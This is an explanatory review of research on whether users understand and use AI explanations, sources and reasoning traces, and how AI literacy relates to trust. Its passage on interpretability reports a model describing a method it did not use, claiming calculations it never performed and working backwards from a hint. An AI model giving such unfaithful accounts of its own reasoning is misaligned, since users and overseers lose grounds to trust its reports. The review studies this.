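If technical people want explanations because they can use them, they should do well when given them. Weber tested this in two more surveys, using two popular tools for explaining AI models. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one around a single prediction. SHAP calculates how much each input, such as a house's location, contributed to the prediction. Both surveys used models that make predictions from tables of data, not chatbots.

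In the survey of opinions on these tools, all 17 participants were computer science students or worked in technical jobs. About as many found the tools helpful as saw no immediate benefit. Participants with several years of data science experience were more confident that they could interpret the output. They also generally found the tools easy to understand, while only one of the less experienced participants did. Half of the experienced group saw some benefit for finding faults, while the less experienced were uncertain or sceptical. This is consistent with people valuing explanations more when they can interpret them. It also shows how much people vary within a group that most surveys would label "technical".

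Confident users do not always succeed, however. In the other survey, 21 people, two-thirds of them computer science students, used the tools to check whether a model that predicts Californian house prices worked properly. Weber had planted two faults in one version of the data. A quarter of the districts with expensive houses had false income figures, and the labels for longitude and number of households were swapped. The swap made latitude seem to matter a great deal to the price and longitude hardly at all, which should look odd to anyone who thinks about it.

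Two participants found one of the faults using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME. Yet participants said they understood the model well, considered the explanations plausible and had confidence in the model. Many of them were inexperienced, so professional data scientists might do better, and neither tool is designed specifically for finding faults. But a technical education alone was clearly not enough to find them reliably. Weber suspects that experienced people mainly use such tools to confirm problems they already have in mind.

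The evidence that experience helps people use explanations is therefore mixed. More experienced people feel better able to read them, but there is no sign here that this helps them catch errors. In Smith and colleagues' survey, builders who knew of system cards, which describe a whole AI product and its risks, rated their usefulness 80 out of 100, while ordinary users who knew of them rated it 69. Builders may find these documents more useful because they understand them better, or because they are the ones who have to choose a model. Giving both groups the same information in everyday language would help show which explanation is right, because only a gap caused by understanding should then shrink.

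Of the three explanations for a difference between technical and other users, curiosity has the weakest support. The evidence for it comes mainly from a few AI experts in the Merlin interviews and from builders' answers to a question that forced them to leave things out. Need has the best support, because the same builders wanted different information when they had to choose a model, and because designers wanted to know a lot about a model they had to work with.

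### Why a survey of engineers can mislead

Even a modest difference between technical people and others can badly distort a survey if it has too many technical respondents. Take a hypothetical example in which 80% of technical people and 50% of everyone else say that understanding the process matters to them. If w is the share of technical people among those who answer, the survey will report

0.80 × w + 0.50 × (1 − w) = 0.50 + 0.30 × w.

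A sample that is 70% technical gives 71%, but the true figure for a population that is 8% technical is about 52%. The survey overestimates by about 19 percentage points, even though every respondent answered honestly. A larger sample from the same places would still give 71%.

The error equals the difference in composition times the difference in opinion, here (0.70 − 0.08) × 0.30. If technical people and others answer alike, the composition doesn't matter. Builders and ordinary users differed by about two points out of 100 in their ratings of importance in Smith and colleagues' survey, so the same skewed sample would be off by only about one point. The skew would matter far more for a question on which the groups differ a lot, such as whether they have heard of model cards. We can't tell from a survey of engineers alone how much the groups differ on a question.

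Such samples are common because many researchers who study AI work in engineering faculties, where students are easy to recruit. For example, *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) surveyed 335 engineering undergraduates at one large public university. Of the 206 who often used chatbots, 193 were studying computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering. This is a reasonable sample for a study of engineering education, but in the hypothetical example it would give a figure of 80% rather than 52%.

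Inviting everyone doesn't guarantee a balanced sample either. In 2023, Texas A&M University ran a survey on generative AI that was open to the whole university. According to *Generative AI Perceptions* (2023), 647 of the first 813 students to respond (80%) came from the College of Engineering. The next largest groups were 30 students from Arts and Sciences and 28 from Education and Human Development. Of the 243 staff who responded, 189 (78%) were from engineering. If these students held the opinions in the hypothetical example, the overall figure for them would be 74%.

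Researchers can correct such a sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but they lose precision. Of the 813 respondents in the Texas A&M sample, 166 were students from outside engineering. If researchers weighted the sample to match a population that is 8% technical, nearly the whole estimate would depend on those 166 people. The margin of error would double from about 3.5 to 7 percentage points, making the result no more precise than one from a random sample of about 200 people.

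Weighting also assumes that the few non-engineers who responded are typical of non-engineers in general, which is doubtful because they are students who chose to answer a survey about AI. Many may also be technical. *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), a later paper based on the same survey, notes that many respondents were from engineering or from science and technology more widely. A physics student counts as a non-engineer here but may have more in common with the engineers than with a history student. The later paper compares students with staff, including on how familiar they were with ChatGPT. Neither this comparison nor the earlier one shows whether engineers care more than others about how a chatbot produces its answers.

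A sample matched to the population by demographics can still include too many people who use AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 960 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Of these, 85% had used ChatGPT, while a Pew survey had put the national figure at 34%. More than half of those who used generative AI called themselves proficient. The researchers suggest that the survey's title, which mentioned generative AI, attracted people who were already interested, and that Prolific's participants know more about technology than the public does.

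These experienced users did not seem to think much about how companies develop AI systems. When Li, Bickersteth and colleagues described an everyday use of a chatbot and asked what could go wrong, 27% of the answers mentioned made-up information, but few mentioned how companies collect their data or whether they are open about what a model can do. People can evidently use chatbots often without becoming interested in how companies develop them, so heavy use is a poor measure of technical background.

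The questionnaire asked whether people had a degree or work experience in computer science, software development or a similar field. However, the main results compare people who do not use generative AI with casual and proficient users, and do not separate out those with a computing background. A comparison by background would show whether technical people notice different risks, but not whether they care more about how a chatbot works, because the survey did not ask about that.

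## What happens when users are shown sources or the model's reasoning?

People often don't open a chatbot's sources, though links seem to protect them slightly against wrong answers. Explanations make people more likely to accept an answer, and in an experiment with 308 people they did so whether the answer was right or wrong. Findings on showing users the model's reasoning vary with the task and with what researchers measure. Explanations and reasoning traces don't reliably show how the model reached its answer, though many users believe they do.

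### Who opens the links?

CNTI interviewed adults in the United States and India who use chatbots at least once a week and follow the news, and watched them use a chatbot on a shared screen. Most took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. They might hover over a link to see which site it led to, but few opened the sources every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

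The interviewees mostly assumed that an answer matched the pages it linked to, because they imagined the chatbot had read and understood its sources as a person would. A link to a health service would therefore reassure them even if the ibuprofen list left out a drug.

Interviewees did check when an answer clashed with what they already believed, or when a mistake could have serious consequences, as with legal rights. Waiting until something seems off doesn't help people much when they are new to a subject, because someone who has never heard of a drug won't notice that an answer leaves it out. The most common way of checking was to ask another chatbot, which may have learned the same mistake from similar text. CNTI chose its interviewees for variety and warns that the interviews can't show how common these habits are.

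In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people opened a chatbot's source links. In August 2024, 308 US adults from Prolific answered eight factual questions with help from a chatbot, and four of its responses included links. 189 participants (61%) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four responses. Overall, participants opened links in 26% of the responses that had them. The rate was 64% in video sessions that the researchers had held in June with 16 other people, who talked through what they were doing and saw suggestions such as asking for sources. People probably check more when a researcher is watching, so CNTI's interviewees may open even fewer links at home.

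These rates are low, given that ordinary users chose links more often than any other feature in Smith and colleagues' health scenario. But the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment were answering trivia questions for a flat fee, and lost nothing if they were wrong. A fairer test would observe people looking up something that affects their own health. Some people may also want links mainly to check the rare answer they doubt.

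Research on whether explanations are worth the effort of reading predates chatbots. For *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) interviewed 21 people about everyday software that adapts to its users. Participants tended to think that viewing an explanation would take more effort than it was worth. In a two-week diary study that followed, 14 people wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

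A simple inequality captures the idea. Let p be the chance, as the user sees it, that an answer is wrong, and d the chance that reading the source or explanation would reveal the mistake. Let L be the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c the effort of reading. Reading is then worthwhile if

p × d × L > c.

Someone who thinks that a chatbot finds exact answers in a database will see almost no chance of an error, and won't check even if checking takes a single click. CNTI's interviewees did check when an answer seemed suspicious or the question was a legal one, which fits because an error was then more likely or could do more harm. The same reasoning fits the users of the Merlin bird app, half of whom would not go out of their way to learn how it worked, since misidentifying a bird does them little harm.

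Users are divided on seeing a model's reasoning. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk chatted with one of six models for 10 to 15 minutes, and then another chatbot interviewed them about it. The researchers kept 1,206 sessions from December 2024 and January 2025, 233 of them with DeepSeek-R1, which displays its reasoning trace. Some users liked seeing how it was "processing its response", while others wanted the display to be optional. The researchers do not say how many held each view and did not measure whether anyone read the traces. Conversations with DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest turns, 7.4 on average compared with about ten overall, perhaps because its long traces took up time.

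Hiding the reasoning behind a button would seem to suit both groups, but the button might raise people's trust even if nobody presses it. This could happen if people trust an answer more because they could check it, as the American in CNTI's interviews did.

### Links, explanations and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues tested whether sources and explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Participants saw responses from "Theta", an invented chatbot, to questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants did not know this. Some responses gave only the answer, and others added a paragraph of supporting detail, three links or both. The researchers assigned these versions to questions at random and recorded how often people's final answers matched Theta's.

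| What Theta's response contained | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers were more plausible. The useful comparisons are therefore within each column. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by nearly five. Adding sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten.

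Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake. When the answer was wrong, participants wanted to ask one 65% of the time if the answer came alone, but only 28% of the time if it came with an explanation.

Sources help most when people open them. One participant in the video sessions asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until a source revealed the error. In the experiment, people who opened a link when Theta was wrong answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links and ignored them. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. People who click may be more careful in general,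 so the links may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

Even so, 63% of people who opened a source for a wrong answer got the question wrong. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but people may not have found the right passage or noticed that it contradicted Theta. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support their answers, and the experiment did not cover such cases.

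Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the chatbot is right. If a is that share, R the rate at which people accept right answers and W the rate at which they accept wrong ones, people will answer correctly in a share of cases equal to

a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W).

Based on the figures in the table, people are correct more often with sources alone when a is below about 0.57, and with sources and an explanation when it is higher. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would be correct in 74% of cases with both and 69% with sources alone. This assumes that people would treat a better chatbot as they treated Theta, which is doubtful because they might learn to trust it more. The calculation also counts every mistake equally. If believing a wrong answer about a medicine is much worse than doubting a right one, accepting fewer wrong answers, as people do with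 sources alone, may matter more than overall accuracy.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had a contradiction like this, and people accepted those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other nine. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the gap. People accepted wrong answers without any explanation about 73% of the time, so a contradiction seems mainly to cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation.

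### How well do people spot flawed reasoning?

An explanation or reasoning trace can help a reader catch a mistake only if the reader notices the flaw in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw one picture with a short text about a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and step-by-step reasoning for the verdict. The researchers had either left the reasoning sound or edited it to omit an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

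People flagged an error in 69% of the contradictory cases, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound ones. If that share of people would flag any reasoning put in front of them, and f is the share who flagged a flawed kind, the share who really noticed the flaw is

(f − 0.155) / (1 − 0.155).

This comes to about 63% for contradictions, 60% for inventions and 28% for omissions. Omissions are hard to spot because every sentence shown can be true. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, in which case they did not overlook a flaw.

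The low figure for omissions matters because models often leave out premises. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models on similar cases and found omissions in roughly 56–68% of it. An AI model did most of this checking, and two people reviewed a sample and agreed with 92% of its judgments. Software might help readers by looking for gaps, but it is also unreliable at this. When the researchers told a model to look for missing premises, it found 90% of the omissions but also flagged half of the sound reasoning.

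People who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.1 and 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7). People who noticed a flaw rated their trust at 2.0. Park and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that an unnoticed error does little to reduce trust. Their warning of "blind trust" is too strong, because ratings were below the midpoint even for sound reasoning.

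Trust was also strongly correlated with agreement (0.82), and people who agreed with the verdict flagged fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less critical, or noticing an error may have led others to disagree with the verdict. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, a limitation noted in its discussion. Its detection rates are probably higher than those in everyday use, because the researchers directly asked everyone whether the reasoning contained an error, and people using a chatbot at home are not asked this.

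Wording affected how often people flagged errors. The researchers rewrote some reasoning to sound confident, with words like "definitely" and "obvious", and some to sound cautious, with words like "might" and "possibly". Participants flagged errors in 40.5% of the confident versions, 47% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the cautious ones, while their trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include reasoning that had no errors, so part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms in the confident versions. The effect was largest for omissions, where readers have the fewest other cues.

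The layout of a model's reasoning may also affect how well users spot errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, general knowledge or logic. The solutions to each problem came in six formats, and the researchers had inserted an error into some of them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a format that set out a plan before carrying it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. But more participants preferred the format with the plan.

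That mismatch between what people like and what helps them is the study's main claim, but the evidence comes from few people. The plan was the favourite of 13 participants (26%) and the plain steps of 11 (22%). Each error rate comes from only about 25 judgments, and two false alarms in 26 would give a rate of 7.7%. Participants' own impressions were also not far wrong. When asked which format was best for critical evaluation, they most often chose the one that breaks a problem into smaller questions (16 of 50). That format came second for finding errors (90.5%), though it also had the highest false alarm rate (20.8%).

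The two studies found very different results for how well people spot flaws, and much of the difference comes from the tasks. Anyone can see and redo a wrong calculation in a school-level arithmetic problem, but a consideration missing from a moral judgment isn't visible, and whether it matters is hard to settle. Reasoning about drug interactions can have both kinds of flaw. Someone might spot a contradiction between two sentences about aspirin but would need medical knowledge to notice that a whole class of drugs was missing.

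### When readers cannot check the answer themselves

People often ask chatbots questions they can't answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basics but could rarely solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

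The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the raw reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
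| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". Their table supports this for one-sided arguments but not for raw traces. People who saw a raw trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation, compared with 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for arguments for and against. They attribute the high figure to people's inability to judge a bare answer, which implies that the explanations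 helped a little.

None of the differences in the acceptance of wrong answers is large enough to rule out chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 95% margin of error for the difference between the group with no explanation and the group with arguments on both sides is about

1.96 × √(0.542 × 0.458/100 + 0.469 × 0.531/100) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points, while the observed difference is 7.3. The true margin is wider still, because each person gave four of these judgments. Arguments on both sides are worth testing with more people, but this study does not establish that they work.

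The later study's results are closer to those of Kim and colleagues than they first appear, because Theta's explanations were also one-sided arguments. Kim and colleagues produced them by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. These explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points, compared with 3.8 points for the one-sided arguments in the later study. A model writes a raw trace before it has an answer to defend, so the trace may contain signs of a problem that a later argument leaves out. That would explain why traces did not make wrong answers more convincing, but these studies did not test this.

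Chatbot users usually see something tidier than a raw trace. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a study in which one group of 25 people rated raw DeepSeek-R1 traces and another rated summaries, using the same five questions about when events had happened. The summaries were easier to read. They scored 4.55 on a five-point scale for whether people had understood the reasoning, compared with 3.46 for raw traces. Raw traces also scored much higher for mental demand (4.65, compared with 2.87) and frustration (4.58, compared with 2.04).

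Bhambri and colleagues did not test whether either version helped people catch errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged 56.2% of answers correctly with a summary and 60.4% with a raw trace. The difference is too small to show that raw traces are better, but there is no sign that easier text improves judgment.

People's ratings of whether an explanation was helpful can be misleading. When participants in that experiment rated a raw trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and their judgments were right only 56% of the time. When they rated a trace as unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and their judgments were right 67% of the time. They may have found a trace unhelpful because it was confused, and confused traces more often led to wrong answers. A company that chose its explanations by users' ratings would tend to pick the convincing ones.

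### A reason is not a record

An explanation can give good reasons for an answer without describing how the model produced it. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces part of the computation Claude uses to add 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the size of the result, and the other works out its last digit, which depends only on the 6 and the 9 and has to be 5. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, the two paths together give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

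When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: 6 plus 9 is 15, so write down the 5 and carry the 1. That method justifies the answer, and anyone can use it to check that 95 is right, but it is not how the model computed the sum.

Training helps to explain the mismatch. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, who describe carrying the 1. It had to learn to do sums in its own weights without such examples to copy, and it developed another method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the full research, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model. Newer models may add numbers differently or use a calculator, but they too learn to explain things largely from human explanations.

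Claude gave the schoolbook account after it had answered. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can change it, so it is more likely to describe the process, and the same research shows that it sometimes does. When Claude wrote out steps to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that the model had computed a matching intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation when they found no evidence of one inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The researchers may have missed a calculation, because their method reveals only part of what a model computes, but they detected the backwards reasoning directly.

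Palod and colleagues cite research from 2025 which found that models are not always faithful to their own reasoning traces, and that a trace can be wrong when the answer is right. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text. Three of the four became most accurate with raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, which people found hardest to follow. Training on correct, orderly steps generated by a program, which people found easiest to follow, gave some of the worst results. This shows that text can help a model reach an answer without being clear to a human reader, so a clear trace is no more likely to be true. It doesn't show that the traces are unfaithful.

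Many users treat a model's justification for an answer as a description of the process that produced it. Of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' video sessions, nine thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers. Some pointed to the numbered steps in its solutions to math problems. Another considered a citation an explanation because it implied that the information came from the cited page. Those who firmly disagreed knew a lot about language models. One said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

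Kim and colleagues conclude that people who know less about language models are especially likely to make this mistake. This is plausible, since teachers can usually assume that pupils followed the steps they wrote out for a sum, and someone who knows nothing about how language models are trained has no reason to treat a chatbot differently. But four of the nine people who made the mistake were among the eight participants who knew a lot about language models. In this small sample, such knowledge seems to have been necessary for rejecting the idea outright, but it was often not enough.

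The experiment with exam problems shows the same confusion among more people. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the raw traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they could match how R1 reached its answer only by coincidence. The traces at least came from R1 while it was working on the problem.

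People can't always use an explanation, even when it is accurate. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, had seven people try a chatbot that recommends laptops. A language model handles the conversation, but a separate program ranks the laptops by fixed rules, deducting points when a laptop misses a requirement. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" shows the exact deductions used to calculate the ranking. Several participants liked having this explanation, but it also caused the most serious usability problem in the test, and four of the seven had trouble interpreting it. One asked why a laptop had a price penalty of 34%, and was confused that another lost points for too little storage, because they had never asked for a minimum amount. The display was accurately reporting a requirement that the program had inferred.

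## Does understanding how the models work change trust and use?

People who say they understand language models, or who do well on tests about AI, tend to be somewhat more cautious about using it. But there is little evidence so far that teaching people how a chatbot works helps them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Trust in chatbots is already fairly high. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults. Between 63% and 70% of respondents, depending on the topic, at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services. The sample matched the population in age, gender and region, but it came from Prolific, and 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. The trust figures are therefore probably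 more representative of chatbot users than of the public.

Lower trust would not necessarily be an improvement. Suppose a lesson makes people more sceptical of everything a chatbot writes, so that they accept its right answers and its wrong answers less often, by the same amount d. If each question has two possible answers and the chatbot is right in a share a of cases, the share of questions that people get right changes by

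(1 − a) × d − a × d = (1 − 2a) × d.

If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and people became 10 percentage points less likely to accept its right and wrong answers alike, their accuracy would fall by 8 points. General scepticism could still be worthwhile where a wrong answer might do serious harm, but for most questions understanding helps only if it makes people more selective about which answers they accept.

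### Students who say they understand language models

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. The 75 students who used it more than once a week averaged 3.43, and the 40 who used it less often averaged 2.85. The 46 who said they understood how language models work averaged 3.06, while the 69 who said they did not or were unsure averaged 3.35.

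The difference between frequent and infrequent users is clear (p = 0.001), but the one for understanding only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). Bouyzourn and Birch estimated that, among students with similar familiarity and frequency of use, those who said they understood had about 0.41 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating (e^(−0.90) ≈ 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.98 (1 would mean no difference). The researchers tested dozens of other relationships in the same data, and a few results this close to the threshold would turn up by chance alone.

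Nobody tested what the students knew, but 77 of them studied computer science. Those students trusted ChatGPT slightly more than the others did (3.29 compared with 3.11), although this difference could also be chance. If technical knowledge lowered trust, they might be expected to trust it less. Frequent use isn't a good measure of understanding either, since regular users in the Searchlight poll were no better than other people at saying how a chatbot answers a question.

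Bouyzourn and Birch write that understanding "reduced" trust, but their survey shows only a correlation. Students who have caught ChatGPT making mistakes may trust it less and also read about why it makes them. One of the four students they interviewed, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, at first trusted ChatGPT to gather information but changed his mind when he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. He knew a lot about machine learning, but he didn't need that knowledge to check the references. The survey also linked trust to frequent use. Frequent use may increase trust, but the researchers acknowledge that people may instead use ChatGPT more when they already trust it.

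### People who know less about AI are more open to it

Across seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who knew more about AI were less keen to use it. When they asked four groups for predictions, between 64% and 74% of each expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more.

In one of these studies, on chatbots, researchers gave 234 US undergraduates a 25-question test on AI and showed them a report that ChatGPT had written. The students then rated how they would use such a tool, if it were free, for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Ratings were about 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer, or about half a point lower for ten more.

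Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who know less about it, and that this awe attracts them. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI felt more awe and were more open to AI products, even though they thought AI less capable and feared it more. People with lower scores were also more willing to let AI do jobs that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, but people with higher scores were more willing to let it do jobs like fact-checking.

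All seven studies measured people's knowledge without changing it, so they can't show that learning about AI makes people less open to it. In a study of 401 people, the link between greater knowledge and less openness remained after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology, desire for autonomy and gender. They did not report the same controls for the undergraduates. Students who know more about AI may write better and need less help. They may also be more aware of the rules, because the test included questions on regulation and good practice.

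The link is also weaker for chatbots than for other AI tools. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data from the 401 people, who had said how often they used five kinds of tool in the previous six months. The calculation below compares people who scored two standard deviations below average on the AI test with people who scored two above.

| Estimated share who had not used the tool | Very low score | Very high score |
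|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants such as ChatGPT | 27% | 35% |
| Image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps | 50% | 82% |

The difference for writing assistants could be due to chance (p = 0.39), but it was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when Inouzhe Valdes used the same controls as Tully and colleagues. A link for chatbots is therefore still possible, though the overall result depends mostly on other products.

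Careless answers could explain part of this pattern. People who click at random do badly on a test and also report using tools they have never tried. About two-thirds of respondents had used a writing assistant, so random clicks would hardly change that figure. But 65% to 78% of respondents, depending on the tool, had never used the others, so random clicks would make low scorers look like unusually keen users of them.

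The same explanation fits the study that compared tasks. In its regression, people who scored one standard deviation above the average rated the two kinds of task about 1.7 points apart on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 points for people who scored one standard deviation below it. The lower scorers may have seen less difference between an opinion piece and a fact check, or some may not have read the descriptions closely. Carelessness is unlikely to explain everything, because Tully and colleagues used attention checks and the undergraduates' result held without the 42% who failed one.

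Even if the link is real, being open to AI is different from relying on it too much. An undergraduate who refuses to use a chatbot avoids its mistakes but also gives up its help. Tully and colleagues treat low receptivity mainly as a problem for companies. They suggest that marketing to less knowledgeable customers could promote an "aura of magic", but they also warn against exploiting these customers. None of the seven studies measured whether knowledge leads to better choices about when to use AI, which is what matters to a user who wants correct answers.

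### What a five-minute video can change

Tully and colleagues warn that explaining how AI works may make it less appealing. An experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, gives some reason to doubt this. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The second presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

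Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. People who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities such as remembering things (5.00 compared with 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 compared with 1.62). Their ratings of bodily capacities such as feeling tired did not differ. People who had seen the machine or tool video gave ratings similar to those of people who had seen no video. The companion group saw more of a mind in the models even though all three videos included the same short, correct account of how models learn from data.

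People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing (4.98 compared with 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). Their trust in the models' output did not clearly change. So explaining the mechanism did not make people more negative about the models, at least in the minutes after a friendly video. Awe might still fade as people learn more than they could from a five-minute video.

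In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and also tested how often people followed a chatbot's answers. They reused the invented chatbot Theta and the two-choice factual questions from Kim and colleagues' study of links and explanations. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction. Participants' final answers matched Theta's 74% to 77% of the time in every group, with no reliable difference between groups. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models but did not make them follow Theta's answers more often.

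People who had watched the machine video were more wary of contradictions. They accepted 57% of the inconsistent answers, compared with 62% across all participants, and 87% of the consistent ones, compared with 85%. This is the experiment's best evidence that explaining the mechanism can make people more selective. However, the researchers had made the inconsistent answers right as often as they were wrong, so someone who rejected more of them would lose as many right answers as wrong ones. A contradiction is probably a better warning sign in an ordinary chatbot, but people would still need another way to spot wrong answers that are consistent.

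### Lessons on how a model is trained

A longer lesson might do more than a video. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. Learners first choose likely next tokens, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose the response human raters would prefer. After each choice, they see their penalty or reward change, and the tutorial explains the idea behind it, such as why models make things up.

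In December 2025, 274 US adults from Prolific completed either this tutorial or a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to give to a charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a hotel it had marked as featured. The tutorial group had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower odds to 4% lower.

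Other parts of the tutorial, rather than knowledge of how models work, may explain this result. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, had participants write persuasive messages, and showed how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. A lesson on sales tactics that did not explain how models work might have been as effective. It is also unclear whether people who resisted made better decisions, since Save the Children is a real charity and a featured hotel may be a good one. Participants were not asked to find factual errors.

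Trust fell by about the same amount after the tutorial (from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale) as after the history video (from 4.91 to 4.54), so learning how models are trained did not cause the drop. Fan and colleagues suggest that both lessons lowered trust because they discussed the limits of AI. If so, a plain warning about those limits could lower trust as much as an explanation of pretraining does.

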